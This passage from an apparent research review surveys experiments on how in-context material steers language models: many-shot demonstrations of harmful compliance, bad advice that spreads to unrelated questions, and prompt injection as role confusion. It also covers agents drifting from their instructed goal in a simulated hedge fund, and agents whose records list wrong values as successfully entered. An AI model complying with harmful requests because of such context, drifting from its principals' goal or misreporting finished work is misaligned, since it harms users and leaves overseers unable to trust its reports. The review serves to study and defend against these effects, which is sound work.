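A learner that counted examples equally would treat one refusal against 32 bad examples as a minor correction wherever it appeared. Discounting older examples could explain the result, but the discount would have to be severe, because the latest example outweighs all the earlier ones together only if the discount factor is below ½. Alternatively, a refusal placed after the request may act as a direct cue for the reply rather than as one more piece of evidence. Chen and colleagues propose that each example has roughly the effect of a small step of fine-tuning and that the refusal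 is a large step back. But their approximation adds the steps together, which gives the same total in any order, so it doesn't explain why position matters so much.

*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) tested whether examples of an assistant answering harmful requests teach a model only that the assistant in this conversation does whatever anyone asks. Dai and Patel gave four open models a mix of up to 128 examples in which an assistant answered harmful or harmless requests, followed by one of 1,404 harmful requests. If the models had learned only that the assistant complies, the two kinds of example would have had the same effect, but their effects differed in all four models.

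Dai and Patel then added harmless examples while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed. This made Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B less likely to comply with the harmful request. Their fitted coefficient for Gemma implies that 31 harmless examples halve the odds of compliance. They detected no effect in OLMo 3.1 32B and a very slight one in the opposite direction in GPT-OSS-20B. The harmful examples always came closest to the final request, so the harmless ones did not reduce compliance by pushing them further from it.

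Under Bayes' rule, harmless examples could make a model either more or less likely to comply with a harmful request. They are evidence for the intended task because they are typical of an ordinary assistant, but they also show an assistant that answers every request. The inference a model draws seems to depend on its training. Dai and Patel tested OLMo at three stages and found that harmless examples increased harmful compliance after supervised fine-tuning, but no longer did after direct preference optimisation. This fits what Arora and colleagues found in small networks, where preference training changed both the prior and how much each example counted as evidence.

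The order of the examples also had a large effect. With 32 examples of each kind, Gemma complied about 35 percentage points more often when the harmful examples came last than when they came first. The difference was about 19 points for Llama and 13 for OLMo, while GPT-OSS-20B resisted in every order. Placing the harmful examples in the middle, with 16 harmless ones after them, gave nearly the same rates as placing them first, with 32 after them.

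### Bad advice that spreads to unrelated questions

In these experiments the examples and the final request called for the same sort of behaviour, but narrow examples can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and Betley and colleagues first observed it in fine-tuning. As *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts, they trained a model to write insecure code, and it then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that did not involve code. *Conditional misalignment* also shows that, after some remedies, models answer standard test questions well but still misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the training context.

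Afonin and colleagues (2026) found that examples in the context can have the same effect without any change to the weights. One can read this as inference about a latent task, because someone who gives reckless financial advice is probably reckless about other things, which makes the examples evidence about the adviser as well as about finance. Afonin and colleagues describe the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context, and report that instructions to prioritize the context strengthen the effect.

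Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, point out that such prompts both expose the model to harmful text and lay that text out as a series of answers with a blank space for the next one. The effect could come from the harmful text itself or from the cue to continue the series.

### The same answers as demonstrations and as documents

To separate the two, Liu and colleagues presented eight harmful answers at a time in two formats. In the demonstration format, each answer followed the user question it replied to, and the prompt ended with an open slot for the assistant. In the document format, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts to consult, without the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 64 questions on a wide range of subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 rated these new answers and counted one as misaligned if it was coherent but clearly bad.

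With reckless financial advice, 30.6% of the answers were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents. With dangerous advice about extreme sports, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten separate sets of eight answers on each subject, and the rate was higher after demonstrations in every set.

Some of the 64 questions touched on money, health or physical risk. Removing them left 35 questions and hardly changed the result (28.6% against 1.1% for finance, and 31.4% against 1.4% for sports). In one case, a person asked for help with loneliness after moving abroad. The model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home after the demonstrations, but suggested learning a few basic phrases after the documents.

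Demonstrations and documents differ in several respects, so Liu and colleagues changed these one at a time, using one set of financial answers.

| How the prompt presented the answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
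| The same log, with an instruction to continue the pattern | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue the pattern | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout therefore made no difference by itself, but an instruction to continue the pattern did, even when the harmful answers were presented as documents. However, the same instruction produced no misaligned answers when Liu and colleagues replaced the harmful answers with sensible ones of the same length.

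The instruction had a similar effect when the context contained retrieved documents, which many products add automatically. Liu and colleagues retrieved documents from a collection that was half harmful and half safe. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of answers to financial questions and 2.6% of answers to sports questions were unsafe. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the behaviour in the documents, the rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5%.

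### Assistant history and tool history

Liu and colleagues also put the same harmful answers either in the assistant's earlier turns or in a tool's output. They ended the conversation with either a neutral message or an instruction to continue the pattern.

With a neutral ending, neither history had much effect, and the rate of misaligned answers never exceeded 4.8%. On the financial material, the instruction raised Gemini's rate to 52.4% after assistant history and 44.8% after tool history. It raised Grok 4.1's rate to 35.2% when the answers were in the model's own earlier turns, but only to 1.0% when they came from a tool. The sports material gave the same pattern, with 19.0% and 1.9% for Grok. Grok's difference is large, but it rests on three sets of answers and is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

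The low rate after neutral assistant history is surprising. On the same 35 questions, Gemini gave misaligned answers in 53% to 58% of cases when financial demonstrations were written out within a single message, but in only 4.8% when the same kind of advice appeared in genuine assistant turns. Bad advice in its own earlier turns was therefore not enough to corrupt Gemini's answers to unrelated questions, at least with a history of eight answers.

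### Models without the gap, and the human audit

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers under either presentation, but each gave only 32 answers per condition, so the true rate could be up to about 11%. Kimi K2.5 showed a 6-point gap when the examples contained false beliefs but almost none when they were about finance. The Qwen and Mistral models with downloadable weights showed no consistent gap, even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. The 30-point gap therefore comes from a susceptible model and is not typical of the models tested.

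More examples did not strengthen the effect in Gemini either. After demonstrations of bad financial advice, 40.6% of coherent answers were misaligned with two examples, 39.7% with eight and 7.8% with 64. Liu and colleagues used a single set of examples here, so the decline may partly reflect which examples they added, but the power law and the belief dynamics formula would both predict an increase. Refusals became more common as the context grew. Perhaps a few reckless answers are evidence of a reckless adviser but 64 are better explained as an attempt to trick the model, which a formula with only two possible personas can't represent.

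An AI judge produced these rates, so Liu and colleagues had people check them. Two annotators labelled 320 answers without knowing which prompts had produced them, and a third person settled their six disagreements. They judged 31.3% of the finance sample and 26.3% of the sports sample misaligned after demonstrations, compared with 0% and 1.3% after documents. The AI judge had missed about 15% of the misaligned answers but rarely labelled an aligned answer as misaligned.

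In a smaller audit of 80 answers from the later experiments, one person confirmed all 14 answers that the judge had flagged and found 20 more that it had missed. All 20 came from conditions in which the prompt told the model to continue the pattern. The sample was chosen to include difficult cases, so it doesn't give an overall error rate, but it suggests that the reported rates for those conditions are too low.

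### Inferring who wrote the text

The harmful answers are identical in both presentations, so a learner that responded only to content would react to both in the same way. Its reactions should differ if it instead infers who wrote the text and whose behaviour it has to continue.

Suppose the latent task is the character of the assistant whose next answer the model must predict. The prior odds that this assistant is reckless are one in a million, and a reckless assistant is five times as likely as a careful one to give each of the eight answers. If the assistant gave all eight, the odds rise by a factor of 5⁸, or about 390,000, and the probability that it is reckless reaches 28%. If strangers wrote the answers and the model is only consulting their text, the answers are equally probable whatever the assistant is like, so the odds stay at one in a million.

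The gap between demonstrations and documents fits this account well, but authorship can't be the whole explanation. If it were, genuine assistant turns would have changed Gemini's behaviour at least as much as invented turns placed in a single message. The model's behaviour apparently also depends on whether the context suggests that the earlier pattern should continue, as an open slot at the end of a list of examples does and a new question from a user does not.

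The experiments with an explicit instruction are weaker evidence for the Bayesian account, because a model can obey an instruction to continue a harmful pattern without inferring anything about character. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that instruction-following alone would produce the same results. They also found a direction in the activations of GPT-OSS-20B that was associated with harmful text and an instruction to continue it, but changing the activations along that direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

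Models can also be wrong about who wrote a text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that the passage's style affected this representation more than the marker showing whose turn it was. Ackerman and Panickssery had tried to give Llama a clearer signal of authorship by adding one vector to the activations for the user's text and another to those for the assistant's. The vectors either had no effect on the unwanted behaviour or disrupted ordinary in-context learning as well.

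A plain statement about the source worked better. Liu and colleagues described the harmful answers as untrusted evidence in a system message, a developer's instruction that takes priority over the user's text. The user's message, which told the model to continue the pattern, was the same with and without the system message. In four tests, the share of misaligned answers fell from between 40% and 56% to zero out of 105. Gemini could still use the untrusted text, and in a separate check it correctly extracted a code from it in all 64 cases. However, the system message changed both the description of the source and the priority of the instructions, so it is unclear from the test which of them helped. They also did not test the defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

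### What short prompts leave out

In most of these prompts, the examples are independent of each other and repeatedly demonstrate one unwanted behaviour. In an agent's transcript, by contrast, mistakes are usually scattered among many correct steps, each step depends on the ones before, and tool results may show that something went wrong. Dai and Patel's experiments come closest to this mixture, and in them adding harmless examples had opposite effects on different models.

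The tested models also did not write the examples themselves. Dai and Patel, for instance, inserted another model's answers as if the tested model had given them. A model assigns high probability to text it wrote, and it may treat that text differently from an unlikely answer attributed to it. Having an agent continue another agent's transcript makes the history more realistic, but the model still did not write it.

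One also cannot simply extend the curves to greater lengths. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents on long contexts and reports that their refusal rates shifted unpredictably with length. Performance had dropped sharply by about 100,000 tokens, even in models that accept more than a million. At that length, a model may ignore an early instruction because it no longer uses the start of its context well, regardless of what it has inferred from the examples.

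Above all, the researcher decides how bad the history is, so such an experiment can measure how a model behaves after eight reckless answers, but not how often the model would give eight in a row on its own.

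## Experiments that edit the model's own earlier turns

An agent may make more errors at step 100 than at step 1 because of its earlier mistakes, because the context is longer, or because the remaining steps are harder. Even a strong correlation between early and late errors doesn't show that one causes the other. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with an error rate of 1% per step, the other half are hard, with a rate of 20%, and no error affects later steps. The second step still goes wrong 19% of the time when the first was wrong, compared with 9.5% when the first was right, because early errors are more common in hard tasks.

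History editing can distinguish between these possibilities. The experimenter changes the model's earlier turns, keeps everything else the same, and measures what the model does next.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task in which every step is equally easy. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In the simplest version, each turn names one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57. The prompt supplies the numbers and each turn supplies the next step, so the model doesn't need to know or plan anything.

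Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes H steps without an error with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and solving for H gives the horizon, the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a 50% success rate, a step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of about 69 steps, and 99.9% gives about 693. This gain of 0.9 percentage points would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon about ten times longer.

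The formula assumes constant accuracy, which the models did not have. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet when the best of them, Qwen3 32B, answered without written reasoning, its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with constant accuracy would do that badly only if it got about one step in 22 wrong from the start. A slowly rising error rate is enough to shorten runs drastically. If the rate starts at 0.1% and grows by 0.1 percentage points per turn, the horizon is 37 steps, compared with 693 if the rate stays at 0.1%.

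The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly for long stretches. They got slowly worse when they had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly, and worse still when they also had to look the numbers up. They therefore seem to have difficulty keeping track of a total while doing something else.

### Injecting errors at a chosen rate

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format and varied the share that were wrong. If all the earlier replies are correct and the model is still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, the cause is length. If accuracy at turn 100 falls as the share of wrong replies rises, the cause is the errors, since the length stays the same, and this effect is called self-conditioning.

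Both effects appeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level after a fully correct history, and it fell further as the share of wrong replies grew. The effect of length was smaller in larger models, but the effect of errors was not. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong replies grew.

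A reply counts as correct if it adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The lower scores therefore reflect new mistakes rather than inherited ones.

Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when its context contained only a sliding window of the most recent turns, and smaller windows helped more. But a smaller window shortens the context as well as removing errors, so this test can't separate the two effects. The method also works only because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, which is rarely true of an agent's work.

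Asking models to check their previous total before each step had mixed results. Gemma3 models became more accurate in the early turns, but the checks used up their context, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks.

### Thinking models

Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, trains thinking models to write out long reasoning before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the injection test on Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong.

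They suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct answer instead of the likeliest continuation. Alternatively, the models may be less influenced by earlier turns because the chat format deletes the reasoning from those turns, so they think about each new turn afresh. The reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected did not refer back to earlier answers, which favours the second explanation. (This is hard to square with the scoring rule. A model that ignored the earlier totals would have to add up all the words again, and the rule would then mark it wrong for restoring the true total.)

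Written reasoning alone doesn't seem to prevent self-conditioning. Gemma3 models that were only prompted to reason step by step still self-conditioned. However, they stopped reasoning if the earlier turns contained none, so the history had to include reasoning too. Changing only the final answers would have contradicted the reasoning before them, so Sinha and colleagues used a program to generate matching flawed reasoning. Gemma3 therefore differed from the Qwen3 thinking models both in its training and in what its context included from earlier turns, and the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

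The protection also doesn't extend to harder problems. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a wrong worked solution to a mathematics, science, coding or puzzle problem, told them to verify it, and asked for a new solution. On competition mathematics, most of the open models scored about 10 to 20 percentage points lower than they did without the wrong solution. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on one set of problems. GPT-5 hardly changed on that set but lost about 6 points on two others.

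Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In runs where a model had itself correctly judged the solution to be wrong, the Nemotron models regained much or all of the lost accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B stayed far below its normal accuracy.

These results are compatible with the running-sum test. In that test, the wrong total is only a number, and a model that reasons at length can work out the right one without it. A wrong solution to a hard problem suggests an approach as well as an answer, and a model may reject the answer but still follow the approach.

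### A ledger with three separate scores

A single accuracy figure may not show which part of a task is failing. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gave Qwen3 8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records, one per turn. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in the context, right or wrong.

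In 20 runs, the count was correct at all 8,000 steps, and errors in copying and adding showed no clear rise. The model did get worse at recognising duplicates. In runs where it had not yet made a duplicate-recognition error, the rate of such errors rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. It missed codes from 150 or 300 steps back, and the number of new codes it wrongly called duplicates rose from 1 to 39, but it did not become worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps back.

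Serval also checked whether earlier errors of other kinds could have caused this, by counting only steps with an entirely correct history. Duplicate errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. The error counts are very small, but they suggest that performance can decline late in a run without self-conditioning.

In a follow-up, Serval edited one reply around step 100 so that its count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still exactly 10 too high about 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

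Most of the uncorrected replies would have counted as correct in the running-sum test, since each count was one higher than the last. The count stayed wrong, but the model did not get worse at adding one. A persistent error like this needs a different remedy from a rising error rate, because stating the correct count once can in principle fix it.

In practice, one statement was often not enough. Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before every record, which made the count go wrong in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. When an exact reminder was added before each record, the count never went wrong, but when neutral text of the same length was added instead, 19 runs had errors. In another 20 runs, the reminder came only once, just after the first mistake. Of the 15 runs that had a mistake, five never recovered and only four stayed correct to the end. The reminders came from an experimenter who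 knew the true count, which a deployed system may not have.

These findings are consistent with the running-sum result. The model failed at the sum but not the count because a lookup and a two-digit addition are harder than adding one. But the ledger shows that an error can persist without spreading, and that late errors can have causes other than earlier errors. Most of the evidence comes from one small model with thinking off, so it is a weak basis for estimating how common each pattern is in larger models.

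### Tasks revealed piece by piece

Users often leave out details and add them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested this with sharded conversations, in which a simulated user reveals a complete task description piece by piece. In one, the user first asks, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

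Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the model received the instruction in pieces over several turns than when it received the full instruction at once. Models that received all the reworded pieces in one prompt kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated about as much as the others. They wrote longer replies, which tend to contain more assumptions about what the user wants.

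Models often gave a full answer before they had the necessary information and then built on it. In the coding and mathematics tasks, the average score was 31 if the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64 if it came in the last fifth. This fits the idea that a premature answer makes a model's later answers worse, but the models chose when to answer, and they may have answered sooner on the problems that were hardest for them.

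Another test comes closer to isolating the effect of the history. The user ends a sharded conversation by restating every piece, so the last message contains the same information as the single prompt that joins all the pieces. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces joined in one prompt | 84.4 | 90.9 |
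| Piece by piece | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Piece by piece, all restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Piece by piece, earlier pieces restated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end recovered 17.5 points for GPT-4o, some of which may be due to the extra attempt. GPT-4o still scored 14.3 points lower than with the joined prompt, even though the last message it received contained everything it needed, so the earlier conversation must account for the difference. That conversation included both the user's fragments and the model's replies, and the test doesn't show how much of the difference the replies caused.

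### Replacing the model's replies with "Acknowledged"

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took completed sharded conversations from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final answer again.

Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same models scored about 0.19 higher with a full instruction than in sharded conversations, so removing their own words recovered only about a seventh of that gap.

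Replacing replies also shortens the context. In a subset of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues therefore added a version that repeated "Acknowledged" until each reply had its original length. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version, so shortening doesn't explain it. (These gains exceed 0.027 because the subset contains different conversations, so they don't mean that controlling for length strengthens the effect.)

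The average effect is small, but it combines large gains and large losses. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software functions and lowered them by 0.133 on coding tasks. It also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average score by 0.149. Among the 1,924 conversations with a simple right or wrong outcome, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. About a quarter of the outcomes changed, for a net gain of 5.6 percentage points.

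Li and colleagues then selected 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than with the full instruction. They replaced one reply at a time and had the model rewrite all the later replies. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement raised the final score. A reply's position in the conversation was a poor predictor of whether replacing it would help.

Luck could explain much of the 63.7% figure. Each conversation had about six edits, and in 157 of the 237 conversations the model had failed outright, so its score could only stay the same or rise. If each replay had a 15% chance of doing better by luck alone, 62% of conversations would have at least one "helpful" edit. Replays do vary, even at the setting that should make a model's output nearly deterministic. Li and colleagues reran 60 of the most influential edits twice, and 17 gave different kinds of result (better,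 worse or unchanged) across the three runs. They compared edited replays with the original conversation. Replaying the conversation unedited would show how much of the improvement is luck.

### Why one effect is large and the other small

Sinha and colleagues compared a correct history with a wrong one, whereas Li and colleagues compared a naturally occurring history, which contains both good and bad replies, with an empty one. Suppose that removing a bad history raises the score by 30 points and removing a good one lowers it by 15. If a third of histories are bad, the average effect of removing them all is zero, even though the bad ones do harm. The losses on coding tasks fit this pattern, since an early draft of a program is often worth keeping.

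The tasks also differ in where the necessary information is. In the running sum, the previous total is the model's only shortcut to the next one. In a sharded conversation, the user's messages contain the whole task, so the model doesn't need its own replies, but removing them still leaves the pieces scattered over several turns. This may be why restating the pieces helped GPT-4o so much more than removing replies helped the average model. The injection test could also make nearly a hundred replies wrong, while the conversations were much shorter.

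The average of 0.027 is therefore poor evidence that a model's own mistakes are harmless in conversation. A comparable experiment would replace only the wrong replies with good ones. A program can do this for sums, but in an open conversation someone would have to know what a good reply was.

### Four explanations

Length alone is the weakest explanation. In the running-sum task, accuracy fell as errors increased, even with length held fixed. In the conversations, the gain remained when the replacement text was as long as the original. Length therefore can't account for either result, though it does matter for smaller models.

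In the ledger, the model kept counting from the altered number, which fits reliance on a wrong stored value. An agent can rely on its record in a similar way. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents just after they had changed a database, then varied both the database and the message that reported the result. When the change had not taken effect, agents completed 28% of tasks if the message reported success and 45% if it reported failure. When the change had taken effect, they completed 49% after a success message and 38% after a failure message. But a wrong stored value can't explain the extra errors in the running sum, because the scoring disregards inherited totals.

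Cheng and colleagues found direct evidence for copying using a puzzle in which the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so one can measure how similar two solutions are. After seeing a wrong solution, models produced new ones that resembled it more closely than those they wrote without seeing it, even when the prompt labelled it as wrong.

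In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked models a question again with one or more wrong answers already in the context, and the models often repeated the wrong answer. Performance dropped by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding for a group of strong models that included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Going from one repeated mistake to five reduced performance by at least another 14%. Wrong answers suggested by the user also hurt performance, so the effect doesn't require the mistake to be presented as the model's own.

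Copying does not explain every result either. In the running sum, each total depends on a new word, so there is usually no old answer to copy. Pakhomov and colleagues also found a case where the result was the opposite of what copying predicts. Their agents were filling in a plan, such as a week of meals, and had entered a wrong value. With a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, 66% of the next few entries were correct, compared with 51% with a neutral note. In another version, the edited record showed the agent entering the correct value, although the plan still contained the wrong one. Copying should have raised the share of correct entries, but the share fell from 50% to 44%.

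One possible reason is that the agent treats its record as a list of finished work and doesn't go back to entries that look complete. This can't be the whole reason, because most of the loss came from entries other than the falsified one. The note and the altered record also appear to come from different speakers, which could have contributed to the gap between them.

The remaining explanation is that the model infers from the errors that the text's author is error-prone. Suppose it starts out expecting an error rate of 1%, as confidently as if it had already seen 100 replies. After 100 more replies with 20 errors, it expects (1 + 20)/(100 + 100), or 10.5%. This explanation predicts the steady decline in the running sum and allows for new mistakes that aren't copies of earlier ones. It also fits the ledger, where a single altered count in about 100 replies would leave the expected rate at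 1%.

Such an inference is a form of self-delusion, as in the earlier example of careful and careless authors. Author inference seems the best explanation for the running-sum result, but the evidence for it is indirect. None of these experiments presented the same wrong totals as someone else's work. If the model is judging its own author, those totals should affect it less. An expected error rate also cannot explain why a count stays exactly 10 too high or why a new solution resembles a rejected one. More than one mechanism must therefore produce these effects, and their relative importance probably depends on the task.

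### Injected errors and natural ones

Experiments that inject errors into the model's earlier turns show that mistakes in the context can cause further mistakes, which observing unedited runs alone can't establish. Like experiments with chosen demonstrations, they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

Natural mistakes tend to occur on hard steps and to look plausible to the model that made them. A model that misunderstands a database may repeat a wrong query even after someone deletes the first one, because the misunderstanding is in its weights, not its context. Correcting the history would then help less than the injection tests suggest. But a plausible error may mislead a model more than a random number would, since the model is less likely to detect it.

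Nam and colleagues partly bridged this gap by injecting the mistake that the model itself made most often on a mathematics or coding problem. On multiple-choice questions they injected a random wrong option, which also did harm, so an error can be harmful even if the model wouldn't naturally make it. Cheng and colleagues injected no errors and had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own solutions. Its accuracy declined from round to round, while majority voting among independent solutions improved accuracy.

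Edits can also create situations that would not arise naturally. When Li and colleagues replaced replies, the user's next messages still responded to the original ones. Editing an agent's record without changing its files or database can make the record false. But agents also produce false records without any editing. Pakhomov and colleagues took their plan-filling examples from runs in which agents declared the task finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases, the plan contained a wrong value that the agent's record listed as successfully entered.

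Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something similar had happened in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions that require research and tools). In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are based on reading the annotations, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective. An agent may also repeat a failed search because it has no better idea, and it would then have done the same with a clean history.

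## Agent simulations and records of real use: drift over long runs

An agent that works for hours writes much of its own context, and what it writes depends on the pressures it meets. Researchers can study this in simulations, where they control the agent's goal and surroundings. They can also use records of real conversations, but the causes of what happened in them are hard to separate.

### A fund manager with two possible goals

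Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a simulated hedge fund to measure goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was instructed to pursue. The agent manages the fund's portfolio, and the developer's system prompt gives it a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. In each step, representing one quarter, the agent receives a budget, looks up forecasts and emissions, and buys or sells stocks. One group of stocks suits the emissions goal and the other suits the competing goal of profit, so every purchase favours one goal at the expense of the other.

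News articles and emails then push the agent towards the competing goal, without ever directly ordering it to switch. For example, an investor may write that pension funds need higher returns.

The main score compares a run under pressure with a baseline run without it:

drift through action = (share of budget in goal-aligned stocks, baseline) − (the same share under pressure)

If the agent puts 80% of its available money into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Negative values count as zero. A second score, drift through inaction, measures how much of the final portfolio is still in the wrong stocks because the agent failed to sell them.

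Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with 20 random seeds each. When the system prompt stated a profit goal, pressure produced action scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

The stronger wording did not prevent drift when the agent had to switch goals. The agent first pursued profit for up to 64 steps as a means to an end, then had to return to minimising emissions. Drift grew with the length of the first phase in all four models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had an action score above zero in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell all its old stocks.

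### Distance from the instruction, or a pattern to follow

After a long first phase, the original instruction is far back in the context, which also contains dozens of examples of the agent pursuing the other goal. To test whether distance causes the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than after a real first phase, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's failures to sell, so distance alone explains little of the drift.

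To test for pattern-matching, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, and the agents that had drifted most in the original test tended to drift most here too. However, most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and they call this evidence only suggestive. An agent that copies random strings never calls its trading tools, which is enough to give it the maximum drift score. The test therefore shows that agents imitate the form of their earlier replies, but not that they adopt a goal from them.

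In a third test, two of the models continued each other's transcripts. GPT-4o mini drifted less when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the first phase. Sonnet sometimes drifted through action when GPT-4o mini had written the first phase, which it had never done after writing that phase itself. Most of these differences were not significant either.

### Taking over from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, returned to the hedge fund with newer models and ran each experiment with ten seeds. Their score allows an agent to recover, because it depends only on the current portfolio:

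drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right stocks − wrong stocks) / total budget

During 30 steps of pressure to give up profit for lower emissions, GPT-4o mini drifted, while every newer model showed little or no drift. Menon and colleagues then took one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten steps, with the profit goal still in the system prompt.

They also repeated the goal-switching test as a takeover. GPT-4o mini worked through an emissions phase of 16 or 32 steps, then ten more steps in which it should have been maximising profit, before a newer model took over. In a goal-reversal test, each model produced its entire history itself. It pursued profit for 15 steps, then the experimenters rewrote the system prompt to demand low emissions, without announcing the change, and let it continue for ten steps.

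Finally, they put the profit goal in the system prompt and a conflicting emissions goal in the user's first message to see which one each model followed.

| Model | Recovered after takeover under pressure | Recovered after 32-step goal-switching takeover | Adopted the reversed goal | Obeyed system prompt over user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Always |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | Not consistently | Yes | Always |
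| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Not consistently | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Partly | Not consistently | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not consistently | Not consistently | No | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Partly | Not consistently | Yes | More often than without thinking |
| Qwen3 235B | No | Not consistently | No | Often |

Only GPT-5.1 held up consistently. Resistance to pressure is therefore weak evidence that a model will correct a bad history. But all the takeovers under pressure started from the same GPT-4o mini transcript, so the ten seeds don't show how much the result depends on that history.

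A model that takes over also inherits the portfolio. Suppose it starts with $100 million in the wrong stocks, receives $10 million per quarter, spends all of it on the right stocks and never sells anything. If prices don't change, its drift score is still 0.5 after ten quarters and averages 0.67 over that period. After the goal-switching takeover, several models named the right goal and bought the right stocks but kept the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt told the agents to use the whole budget, including existing investments. The inherited portfolio can't fully explain the drift in the takeover under pressure, because Qwen3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse after taking over.

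### Obedience and the model's own record

Menon and colleagues found only a weak link between reliably putting the system prompt first and resisting drift. Knowing which instruction has priority is apparently a different skill from noticing that a long record contradicts it. Qwen3 235B often obeyed the system prompt in the direct conflict, but it took on GPT-4o mini's drift and failed the reversal test. The Gemini models switched to the new system goal in the reversal test, even though they usually obeyed the user in the direct conflict.

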